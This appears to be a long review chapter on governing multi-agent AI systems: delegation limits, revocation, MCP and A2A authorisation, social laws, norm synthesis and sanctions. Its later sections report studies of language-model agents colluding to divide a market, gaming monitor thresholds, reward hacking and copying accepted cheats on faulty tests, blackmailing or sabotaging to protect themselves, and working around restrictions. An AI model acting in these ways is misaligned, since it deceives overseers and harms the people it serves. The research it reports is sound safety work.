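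ATC examines each message before it enters the shared conversation. It converts the message into a vector and measures how far this lies outside the agent's own role and how far it extends into other agents' roles. It also checks for kinds of statement that the agent's role does not allow and for breaches of the contract. A weighted sum of these four measures gives a drift score. If a message has strayed from its role, ATC has a language model rewrite it and scores the new version before releasing it.

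The hardest test used twelve agents from at least five model families working on office tasks that involved permissions and approvals. In one variant, a correct result reached an agent that had no authority to act on it.

| Control | Tasks completed | Messages judged in role | Tasks completed in the variant | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role descriptions only | 59.2% | 67.4% | 39.8% | 24.3 s |
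| Fixed order of communication | 66.8% | 78.2% | 55.2% | 28.5 s |
| ATC | 76.4% | 93.5% | 68.4% | 32.4 s |

ATC helped these teams stay organised, but no agent in them was trying to get a harmful message past the check. An automated judge decided which messages were in role, and even by its count about one in fifteen was not. That rate may be acceptable for teamwork, but it is too high for a security control. An agent can also give false or dangerous information while staying in role, so ATC can't replace a monitor that blocks forbidden actions.

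### One purchase, two delegates

Some limits apply to a whole task and can't be enforced by checking each agent's credential separately. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that is allowed to buy only one item. It delegates the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Neither has more authority than the original agent and both obey their limits, but together they buy two items.

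The remedy is a shared record of how much of the limit remains. Before agent A places an order, the system checks that one item is left and reserves it, reducing the count to zero. Agent B then has nothing left to reserve. The check and the reservation must be atomic, meaning they happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise both agents could read the count as 1 before either had changed it, and both would buy.

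A single agent can also exceed the limit by retrying. If an order times out, the shop may already have processed it. The usual solution is to give the order an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so the shop can recognise duplicates. But a language-model agent may respond to the timeout by making a new plan, such as trying another shop or splitting the order, and the new request won't carry the old identifier. The reservation therefore has to be tied to the user's task rather than to a particular request.

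### When a restriction gets lost on the way

A limit can also disappear between the approved policy and the service that carries out the action, as when permission to email one summary, S, to Alice became a general permission to send mail. Zhou and Zhang express the condition that this breaks as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects they let through, α describes these effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows. The implementation must allow only effects that the policy allows.

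In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains only the delivery of S to Alice. The general permission also lets the agent send S to Bob, or a different file to Alice, so the condition fails. It fails even if the agent never sends either message, because the condition concerns what the implementation allows, not what the agent does. An implementation that blocked some permitted emails would satisfy the condition, but would also prevent some useful work. To repair the example, the mail service or a component in front of it must check the recipient and the content.

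Anyone who wants to verify the condition needs to know what each tool can do. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which list the data a tool may access, where it may send them and what it may change. Developers would have to keep these contracts up to date, because a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service discloses more than before, even if its name and inputs stay the same.

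### Taking a permission back

Delegation complicates revocation, because an agent may have the same access from several sources. VERA, another system in Zhou and Zhang's review, represents delegations as arrows in a graph, and revoking a delegation removes its arrow. The agent that the arrow pointed to keeps its access as long as an independent chain of authorisation still leads to it. For example, if two managers have each authorised a reviewing agent and one withdraws authorisation, the agent can continue working for the other.

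Revoking an agent's permission can prevent less the further an operation has progressed. Before the agent submits a request, revocation can stop the operation entirely. It can also block further reads of a database, but copies the agent has already made need separate controls. Once the agent has submitted a request, cancelling its credential doesn't cancel the request, and only the service handling the request can still stop it. Revocation can't undo a completed operation, such as sending information to someone.

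The hardest case is an operation with an unknown outcome. Suppose agent A reserves the one permitted item, places an order and gets no reply. The user then revokes the grant. Revocation blocks a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first succeeded. If the system treated the order as failed and released the reservation, another agent with a new grant could buy a second item. The system should therefore keep the reservation and record the outcome as unknown until the shop confirms what happened. Even if the grant were still valid, a retry would be safe only if the shop could recognise it as a duplicate.

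### What the standards cover

Two standards address parts of this problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents give each other tasks. Authorisation is still optional in MCP's July 2026 revision (WorkOS, 2026). Servers that implement it follow OAuth, the long-established standard used for most requests to let one application access another on a person's behalf.

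Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires MCP servers to accept only tokens issued specifically for them. A server that calls another service must get a separate token for that service and may not pass on the one it received. To prevent confused deputies, a server that acts as a go-between for another company's service, using a single fixed identity there, must get the user's consent for each new client that registers with it.

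These rules stop a token for one server from working on another. They wouldn't stop the smart-lock attack, because the lock agent would present its own valid token to the right server. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) describes the July changes as an application of existing OAuth practice, not a new model. According to *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, an analysis by the security vendor Tigera, the specification still doesn't cover agent identity, authorisation of individual requests, delegation or audit.

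It is also unclear how many servers follow the current rules. In *Agent authorization, on the record*, Brennenstuhl is checking 39 public servers against 23 requirements, but by early November the dataset covered only 611 of the 897 combinations.

The A2A standard reached version 1.0 in March 2026. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops an identity service for agents, explains that the standard lets an agent pause its task and ask for authorisation when it lacks the authority for a step. The request goes back up the chain of delegation until it reaches someone who can decide. For example, if an agent several steps down the chain needs to restart a payment service, the engineer who started the task can approve or refuse.

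But A2A doesn't define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Its messages also have no field for the requested operation, so the receiving agent has to infer the operation from the text. A checkpoint between two agents therefore has no named action to compare with its rules. AGNTCY sketches a token that could supply much of what is missing. The token would identify the user, the agents in the chain, the task, the permitted action, the service where that action is allowed and an expiry time. AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet, and its current system checks which tools each agent may use regardless of the task.

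The working group that maintains OAuth has begun to examine whether the standard's assumptions still hold when software agents act with less human involvement. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the group's proposals are at different stages and that discussing a proposal doesn't mean the group has accepted it. For now, a company whose agents delegate to one another has to decide for itself what each approval covers, how long it lasts and how it can be revoked, and get its partners to honour those decisions.

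## Can rules of acceptable behaviour be designed in advance?

Unlike an access rule, a norm can require an action as well as forbid one, and an agent may be able to break it. Norms also help agents predict each other's behaviour. If every agent has to release a server's maintenance connection within a minute, an agent that finds the connection busy knows it's worth waiting.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

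An obligation requires an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a permission allows one. Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2007) write all three in the same form in *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*. Each norm specifies an agent, its role, an action and any constraints on that action, followed by the times at which the norm is declared, takes effect and expires.

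In one of their examples, a sale at time T creates this norm:

⟨O(buyer) pay(seller, price), T + 1, T + 1, T + 5⟩

O stands for obligation, P for permission and F for prohibition. The sale triggers the norm, and T + 5 is the deadline. If the sale takes place at time 10 for 120 euros, the buyer has from time 11 to time 15 to pay.

An obligation needs a deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, point out that a seller who owes a receipt "sometime" can never be in breach, because she can always promise to hand it over later. If people must leave a building within 10 minutes when an alarm rings, and the alarm keeps ringing, a program that renewed the obligation every second would keep pushing the deadline back. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk therefore let a norm block later applications of itself. The designer must also decide whether an obligation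 continues after its deadline is missed. The duty to pay a bill normally does, but the duty to deliver a wedding cake lapses once the wedding is over.

Two sensible norms can contradict each other. Suppose the buyer's company has forbidden payments above 100 euros until time 50:

⟨F(buyer) pay(anyone, price) ∧ price > 100, 0, 0, 50⟩

Kollingbaum and colleagues look for a conflict between two norms by checking whether both can apply to the same agent and action, whether their constraints can be satisfied together, and whether their active periods overlap. All three are true here. The buyer breaks one norm by paying 120 euros and the other by not paying.

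They resolve the conflict by narrowing one of the norms. The prohibition could exempt this payment and otherwise stay the same. Limiting the obligation to payments of at most 100 euros would remove it entirely, since the price is 120 euros, and the seller would get nothing. A program can find the conflict and work out both repairs, but the designer has to specify which norm to narrow.

### Traffic laws for a grid of robots

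A social law avoids many such problems by fixing the restrictions before any agent runs. Shoham and Tennenholtz designed several such laws for mobile robots on an n-by-n grid, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse. A robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring square in one unit of time, except that the first move after a stop takes longer, c units. Robots receive destinations at random times. Two robots collide if they are on the same square.

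Their first law assumes that the robots can't sense one another. Every robot must keep moving along the same fixed path, which snakes down through the rows and returns up the last column. Because the path visits every square once and all robots move at the same speed, the gaps between them never change and no robot hits another. But on an n by n grid, the path is n² squares long. On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot needs 9,999 steps to return to the square it has just left.

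The second law assumes that each robot can detect others on adjacent squares, and that there are few robots, on the order of √n for an n by n grid. With ten robots on the 100 by 100 grid, the law lays a coarse grid of one-way streets over the original, dividing it into blocks of 20 by 20 squares. The side of each block, in squares, is twice the number of robots. Neighbouring parallel streets run in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on a column has priority. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it enters the block that contains its destination.

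Inside the block, the robot follows a set row to a starting point and waits there. It then chooses its own path through its destination to a common end point, which it must reach in exactly 38 steps. Because the number of steps is fixed, whichever robot set off first is always closer to the end point, so two robots can't be on the same square at the same time.

If a robot alone on the grid could reach its destination in t steps, the second law guarantees that it will arrive within t + 2n steps plus terms that grow more slowly than n. When t and n are both 100, that is about 300 steps plus the smaller terms, which aren't negligible on a grid of this size. Most of the extra 200 steps come from the compulsory wait inside the block. A robot can switch itself off while it waits, so over long distances it uses hardly more energy than it would alone. If restarting is easy, the designer can drop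 the wait, and the journey takes about ct steps, or 150 when c is 1.5.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also give a law for larger numbers of robots, up to nearly n. All robots circulate through the whole grid in laps. Each takes a shortest path of its choice from the bottom right to the top left, then returns along the top row and down the last column. Again, robots that started at different times are at different distances from the end point, so they can't meet. This law requires no sensing. A lap on the 100 by 100 grid takes 396 steps, which is much faster than the snake, though a robot that receives a new destination halfway round may have to wait for its next lap.

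| Law | Sensing required | Robots on a 100 by 100 grid | Time to a destination 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single snaking path | None | Up to 99 | Up to 9,999 |
| One-way streets with a wait | Adjacent squares | About 10 | About 300, plus smaller terms |
| One-way streets without the wait, c = 1.5 | Adjacent squares | About 10 | About 150, plus smaller terms |
| Laps of the whole grid | None | Up to 99 | Under 400 from the start of a lap |

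### Finding a useful law by computer

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand and then asked whether a computer could find one for any group of agents. In their general model, an agent is always in some state and chooses among actions. A law is a list of pairs (a, φ), each forbidding action a in every state where the condition φ holds. For example, the one-way system includes the pair (move left, the robot is on an odd street).

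A law changes what an agent can count on. Without traffic rules, a driver who turns left at a junction may complete the turn or crash, depending on the other cars. The right rules ensure that she completes it. Each further restriction on other drivers makes her actions more reliable, but it also applies to her and leaves her fewer actions to choose from.

The designer marks some states as focal, meaning that agents may start there or want to get there. A law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, an agent in s₁ has a lawful plan that is certain to reach s₂ as long as the others obey the law. A law that forbids all movement prevents every collision but isn't useful.

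Finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law efficiently, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved this by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle, into a question about laws. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause on a list holds, where a typical clause is "x or y or not z". In the translation, an agent has to pass through one state per clause. It can leave the state for "x or y or not z" by the action "x", "y" or "not z", but each action works only if the law forbids its opposite. If the agent uses "x" to leave one state, the law must forbid "not x", so the agent can't use "not x" to leave another. A law that gets the agent through every state therefore gives a solution to the puzzle.

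Limiting the number of possible transitions from each state to about log n, where n is now the number of states, doesn't make the problem tractable by itself. It becomes solvable in polynomial time, which in practice usually means fast enough, if three more conditions hold:

- The number of focal states is fixed.
- The plan between two focal states always passes through the same sequence of states.
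- The plan has at most about log n / log log n steps.

The limit on plan length keeps the number of plans to examine down to about n, since log n choices at each step give (log n)^(log n / log log n) = n plans. With a million states, there are roughly 20 choices per state and plans have four or five steps. If the designer drops any one of the three conditions, the problem is NP-complete again.

Another restriction, which seems closer to how engineers build robots, is to describe an agent by separate components, such as its position and the angle of its arm, and require that only a few laws affect each one. Twenty components with two settings each describe about a million states, but there are still few enough laws worth considering to test them all. Since the designer computes the law only once, before the agents start, even a slow search may be acceptable.

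### Choosing among useful laws

Several laws may be useful, and some restrict agents more than they need to. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, call a useful law minimal if no other useful law imposes only part of its restrictions. Their example is a ring of stations around which automated vehicles carry goods. If every vehicle must keep moving clockwise, none collide and each can reach any station within one circuit. That law isn't minimal, because a designer could also let a vehicle rest whenever the station behind it is empty. The resting vehicle must move on as soon as another arrives at that station, so it never blocks the others.

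The weaker law leaves a vehicle freer to adapt when its task changes, but requires it to see what is behind it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore propose simplicity as a second criterion, which favours laws that less capable agents can follow. A designer with cheap vehicles might prefer the stricter law. Removing superfluous restrictions from an existing law is computationally hard in general.

Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge later stated the designer's aim as a formula in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which can express claims such as "these two agents can keep the junction clear whatever the others do". A computer then looks for restrictions that make the formula true. Ågotnes and Wooldridge added a cost for imposing each law and allowed several aims with different priorities, so that the designer looks for the best compromise. Sun and Robaldo, in *Norm Creation in Proposition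 Control Games*, report that finding an adequate law is NP-complete and that finding the best one is at least as hard. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, also used ATL formulas to specify when a law forbids an action, and showed that finding a law remains NP-complete.

### Norms drafted by language models

All these methods require somebody to write a formal description of the agents first. Language-model agents, however, usually get their norms in ordinary language. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts a classic rule, which obliges agent A to pay a fee if it enters a park, with an instruction to be a helpful assistant. A program can check exactly whether an agent has followed the rule, but the effect of the instruction depends on how the model interprets it and on tendencies the model acquired in training.

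Language models can also draft norms, but the drafts may be impossible to enforce. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant attendance rule that relies on staff testimony, although the restaurant records only check-ins. The rule reads well, but nobody can tell from the records whether an employee broke it.

Their alternative divides a rule into its scope, trigger, required conduct, evidence and procedure. A program collects candidates for each part from templates, the available records and a language model, then searches for a combination that fits together. It changes one or two parts at a time, keeping every improvement and sometimes accepting a worse combination so that it doesn't get stuck. After 200 steps, it turns the selected combination into prose.

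Kong and colleagues tested this on 88 goals, with GPT-4o-mini as the drafting model. GPT-5.1 graded the text, and a separate program checked whether the rule was feasible given the records.

| Method | Text quality | Passed the feasibility check |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for a rule | 68.8% | 0% |
| Search without model-written candidates | 67.2% | 77.3% |
| Full search | 81.0% | 51.1% |

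Drafting the rules with GPT-5.1 improved the prose, but simply asking it for a rule still produced none that passed. Adding the language model's candidates to the search made the rules more readable but less often feasible. Human annotators saw a smaller difference, judging 75.0% of the full search's rules executable and 81.3% of those written without the model's candidates. Their judgements agreed only moderately with the automatic check, so the zero in the first row probably overstates the failure. On 53 tasks based on real documents, such as GitLab's staff handbook, simply asking the model produced feasible rules 62% of the time, but those tasks already specified the trigger, the required conduct and the evidence.

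A designer who uses a language model to write norms should give it an accurate list of what the system records. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, incorrect descriptions of the environment reduced quality by 9.7 percentage points, while irrelevant additions reduced it by only 2.1. They didn't run agents under the rules, so the experiments don't show whether a norm would help. A rule that everyone can check may still stop agents from reaching their goals.

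### When somebody disobeys

Every guarantee about the robots holds only if all of them obey the rules. If one robot on the snaking path stops, the robot behind can't sense it and drives into it. Under the one-way system, the follower can see the stopped robot and halt, so a queue is more likely than a collision. Shoham and Tennenholtz asked how vulnerable a society would be to such rogue agents and left the question for later work.

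Agents may break a social law by accident or for gain. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz note that an agent with a faulty sensor may not know which state it is in, and so may break a law it is trying to follow. In the 100 by 100 grid, a robot that skips the compulsory wait saves about 200 steps while the rest keep waiting, and its owner may decide that this is worth the risk of a collision. The programmers for Stanford's planned building at least belonged to one department, but an open society admits agents from owners who share no employer and whose code the designer never sees. As Sun and Robaldo observe, nothing in a social law guarantees that these agents will comply.

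Agents that obey the rules behave predictably, which helps their peers but also helps an adversary. For example, anyone who sees a robot on the snaking path once can work out where it will be an hour later.

Designers of rules for language models can't assume that an agent has a part that handles norms. In older research, as *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out, the experimenter built the agents and therefore knew how a norm would affect their choices. According to *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), a norm-capable agent has to identify which norms apply, recognise breaches, and weigh the consequences before deciding whether to comply. Recent experiments suggest that current models are poor at identifying norms they haven't been told. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer joined a debating community that shared its reasoning only with members who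 followed an unfamiliar norm. Agents that had only a memory of earlier rounds consistently failed to learn the norm, even when they ran on frontier models.

The experiments in *NormGym* (2026) help explain such failures. Agents learned from their own violations, but not from watching others break a norm or comply with it. A new agent that learns this way would have to break each unwritten norm before learning it, which is dangerous when the norm prevents collisions. The operator should therefore state the norms when an agent joins.

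Even an agent that knows a norm may have reason to break it. A designer can make breaches impossible, penalise them, or choose laws that agents have no incentive to break. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) explores the last approach.

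## What makes agents keep to the rules?

A designer regiments a norm by making it impossible to breach. For example, a monitor that blocks every email containing a secret file regiments the ban on leaking that file, because an agent can attempt the breach but can't complete it. With sanctioning, agents can still breach the norm, but the system detects and penalises breaches.

### What a designer can make impossible

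Regimentation works if the forbidden action has to pass through a checkpoint and the checkpoint can detect it in time to block it. It doesn't work for obligations, because a checkpoint can't make an idle agent act.

Norms about physical conditions are difficult too. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) considers buildings where agents with different owners control systems such as the heating. A program can check each command against a model of the building and block one that would overheat a flat. But the temperature may still exceed the limit because of a hot afternoon or an error in the model, so the program regiments the command and not the temperature. Ghoroghi therefore wants a safe default setting to take over after each refusal, and monitoring to continue after each approval. Agents may also share a limited resource, such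 as the capacity of a power line. Each approved request then leaves less for the others, which gives agents a reason to submit theirs first.

Other breaches consist of a pattern of actions that are each allowed. For example, two firms that each make two products may divide the market, so that each is the only seller of one product and can charge more for it. Each firm is free to decide how much to make, so no single decision breaks a rule. The breach can be detected only after several rounds of trading, when it is too late to block it.

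### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a breach gains an agent g, the chance of detection is p and the penalty is S. If the agent keeps its gain even when caught, breaching earns it g − pS more on average than complying. An agent that cares only about its average payoff therefore has no reason to breach if

pS ≥ g.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition to design sanctions against market division. Its market is based on an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024). In one version, firm 1 makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and firm 2 has the reverse costs. Each product sells for 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the total number of units the two firms make.

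If the firms compete, each choosing the quantities that earn it the most given what the other makes, each earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at $70 and earn 60 × (70 − 40) = $1,800. Dividing the market therefore gains each firm $356 a round. For the penalties that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose, the condition gives these results:

| Penalty | Cost to the firm | Chance of detection needed |
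|---|---|---|
| Fine of 35% of the round's profit | $630 | 57% |
| Fine of 75% | $1,350 | 27% |
| Fine of 100% | $1,800 | 20% |
| Suspension for five rounds | About $7,220 in lost competitive profit | 5% |

When detection is rare, the penalty has to be very large. At a 2% chance of detection, it would have to be about $17,800. A fine capped at the round's profit would not deter the firm, since even losing all of that profit would cost it only $36 on average. The operator would have to improve detection or suspend the firm for at least 13 rounds.

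The calculation also assumes that detection takes one round. If the detector needs five rounds of evidence, a firm can gain about $1,780 before it is caught, and a single 35% fine wouldn't deter the firm even if detection were certain.

Wrongful fines also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less rewarding. Suppose the detector catches 60% of guilty firms. A 35% fine then costs a guilty firm 0.6 × 630 = $378 on average, slightly more than the $356 it gains by dividing the market. But if the detector also fines 10% of innocent firms, an innocent firm loses about $51 on average. A guilty firm then loses only $327 more in fines than an innocent one, which is less than the $356 gain, so dividing the market is profitable again.

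An agent that can return under a new identity never has to pay a fine larger than the price of that identity. If registering again costs $100, the firm can abandon its old name whenever the fine is higher, so no fine will deter it. One remedy is to link each agent to a verified person, as SAGA does. Another is to hold a deposit, which would have to be at least $1,780 if the chance of detection were 20%. A good reputation can serve the same purpose if newcomers have to earn it slowly, but an attacker can create many agents that vouch for one another. Bijani (2013), in *Securing Open Multi-agent Systems Governed by Electronic Institutions*, notes that most trust services used reputation algorithms that can't prevent this.

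### Laws that agents have reason to keep

Penalties are unnecessary if no agent can do better by breaking the law. Tennenholtz studied agents that judge each action by its worst possible result. This suits a contractor who has promised to finish a certain number of tasks and wouldn't risk falling short for a chance of finishing more. A stable social law guarantees such agents an adequate payoff, and none of them can guarantee itself more by breaking the law while the others obey. All the actions the law allows an agent must also give it the same payoff, so that it has no reason to ignore any of them.

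In Tennenholtz's example, two agents each choose among four investments, A, B, C and D. The second agent's payoffs look like this:

| Second agent's choice | If the first chooses A | If the first chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

A law that assigns each agent one investment isn't stable. If the first agent has to choose A, the second can switch to D and be certain of 2. A law that merely forbids C and D is stable, because the second agent doesn't know whether the first will choose A or B. It is sure of 1 if it obeys but might get 0 if it doesn't. The first agent is in a similar position.

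The law is stable only because each agent still has a choice, so it fails if one agent can predict what the other will choose. It can also fail if an agent is willing to gamble. For example, an agent that maximises its average payoff would switch to C as soon as it thought the first agent was more likely to choose B than A.

Not every situation has a stable law. In another of Tennenholtz's games, each agent has two actions, and whichever pair the law prescribes, one agent gains by switching. Allowing both actions doesn't help. Finding a stable law is NP-complete in general, but there is an efficient algorithm if one agent has far fewer options than the other.

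### Institutions that run as software

Open systems usually need a mixture of blocking and penalties. In the early 2000s, researchers developed electronic institutions, which are machine-readable descriptions of how agents may interact. An institution defines roles, the scenes in which agents meet, the messages each role may send in each scene, and how agents can move between scenes. An auction might have auctioneer and bidder roles, with separate scenes for registration, bidding and payment. In the bidding scene, a bidder may make an offer but may not close the auction, and only the winner goes on to the payment scene.

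AMELI, which Esteva and colleagues presented in 2004, is middleware for running such institutions, meaning software that sits between the agents and the network. It carries out the scenes and applies the norms, and the designer doesn't need to know how the agents work inside. It can block a message that the current scene doesn't allow, but it can't force the winner to pay, so the institution needs a penalty for not paying, such as keeping the winner's deposit. As Ghoroghi points out, these penalties matter only to agents that value what the institution controls. A ban, for example, won't deter an agent that never intends to return.

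Agents have to know the rules to follow them, but an adversary who knows the rules can use them to infer secrets from other agents' messages. Bijani gives the example of laboratories that answer researchers' questions about proteins. The identities of two proteins may be public while the fact that they combine is commercially valuable. Suppose the rules let a laboratory send a certain reply only if the two proteins combine. Anyone who knows this rule and receives the reply learns that they combine, even though the reply doesn't contain that information. Encryption and access control don't prevent this, because the laboratory is sending a permitted message to a permitted recipient. In the system Bijani studied, agents can publish rules for others to adopt, so an adversary could deliberately publish a rule with such a condition.

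Bijani's remedy is to label the items in the rules by how secret they are and have a program check whether anything public depends on something secret. The check can run before the agents start or while they interact. If the labels are correct, it guarantees that the rules don't leak secrets in this way, but he acknowledges that realistic security requirements are hard to express as labels.

### A governance graph for a market

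Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built an institution of this kind for language-model agents, each running one of the two firms. It is based on a governance graph, whose nodes are the standings a firm can have and whose arrows are the permitted changes between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, then fined, then suspended. Other arrows lead back to active, so a firm always has a way to recover.

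A program called the Oracle searches public market data for signs of collusion, such as firms changing their output together or each specialising in one product. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model. A second program, the Controller, can then change a firm's standing, but only by a transition shown in the published graph. The Controller records the evidence and the result in an append-only log.

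Warnings carry no fine, but repeated violations lead to larger fines. A firm that diversifies for two rounds can earn a credit that reduces its fine. Before each decision, every firm receives a notice of both firms' standing and how it can restore its own.

The experiment compared three regimes. In the first, agents were told only to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion and market division and warned that somebody might monitor them. In the third, they were subject to the institution. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings ran 15 times per regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. A collusion score from 0 to 4 measured how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the levels expected under competition.

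| Result | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Sanctions lowered the average score in all six configurations. The ban in the prompt had no reliable effect. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok played itself, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

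Requests in a prompt have also failed to stop models from reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, reports that on one task, reward hacking occurred in 80% of runs with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

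The institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines, 303 warnings and 12 suspensions, so its effect didn't come from the threat of penalties alone. If the agents had worked out in advance that collusion would be unprofitable, they would have incurred few fines. Either the expected penalties were too small at first, or the agents changed course only after receiving notices and losing money.

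The experiment doesn't separate these two influences. Agents under the institution received fines, but unlike agents with the written ban, they also received regular feedback and specific advice to diversify across products. A fourth regime with the same feedback and advice but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered. The outcome measure also overlaps with what the Oracle monitors, since both use specialisation and concentration. A firm that followed the advice would improve its collusion score whether or not customers benefited. Profits fell by about 16% compared with the market without rules, partly because of the fines.

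Firms could also game fixed thresholds. The institution grants relief only if the concentration score, which is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, is 0.65 or less. A firm with 77% of a product's sales would pass, because 0.77² + 0.23² is just under 0.65. The notices named the behaviour that the Oracle was monitoring, but not the thresholds, so the results don't show what a firm would do if it knew them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge the risk of gaming, and note that their market had only two firms, which couldn't talk to each other.

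### When agents see a breach succeed

Agents that can see one another's work may treat an unpunished breach as permission. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if its program passed the faulty test.

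When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label accounted for part of the effect. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. When the record also stated that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. This fits *NormGym*'s finding that agents learned little from seeing others break a norm, and suggests that visibly penalising one agent may not deter the rest.

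Rejecting the cheat from the start also gave only limited protection. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that a cheat in the record shows agents how to cheat, as well as implying that they may. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and the cheat showed how to pass it. Removing rejected cheats from the record might therefore help, but Vaid didn't test that.

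Some agents cheated even when no teammate had cheated first. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that statement, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. When the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, a warning in the team chat reduced cheating to 20%. Once the record showed it as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

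Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The results show that testing an agent alone can give a misleading picture of how it will behave in a group, but not how often such a cascade would begin in ordinary use.

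### Training agents to comply

Unlike the other models in Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. No penalty was needed, which suggests that training can make a model keep a rule even when breaking it would be to the model's advantage. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain the contrast.

More direct evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic. The study tested models in fictional situations where an agent could protect itself or reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained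 the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3%.

Training on material unlike the test also worked. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, was as effective as the examples with explanations and carried over better to a broader set of tests. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

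Training on situations like those in the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models trained with the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

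In *Institutional AI*, the theoretical companion to the market experiment, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training can't be enough. A model may acquire goals its developers didn't intend and hide them during tests, and agents that behave well alone may still collude. Some evidence supports their caution even for Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted a form it should not have, with minimal real-world impact. Other Anthropic case studies examine failures such as agents altering records and hiding a change to a program.

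Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using an institution's sanctions as training feedback. However, the agent could learn to protect its balance instead of keeping the norm. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) showed that reinforcement learning can lead an agent to put a displayed payoff ahead of its actual task, even in new settings.

Trained compliance can work even where nobody would detect a breach, which is where sanctions are weakest. But only those who control the training or choose the model can use it. A company that runs all its own agents can pick a model that has kept to the rules in tests, preferably ones where it saw other agents break them. The operator of an open society usually can't check how other owners' agents were trained or instructed, so it has to rely on blocking and penalties for those agents.

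## How can an agent randomise and still do its job?

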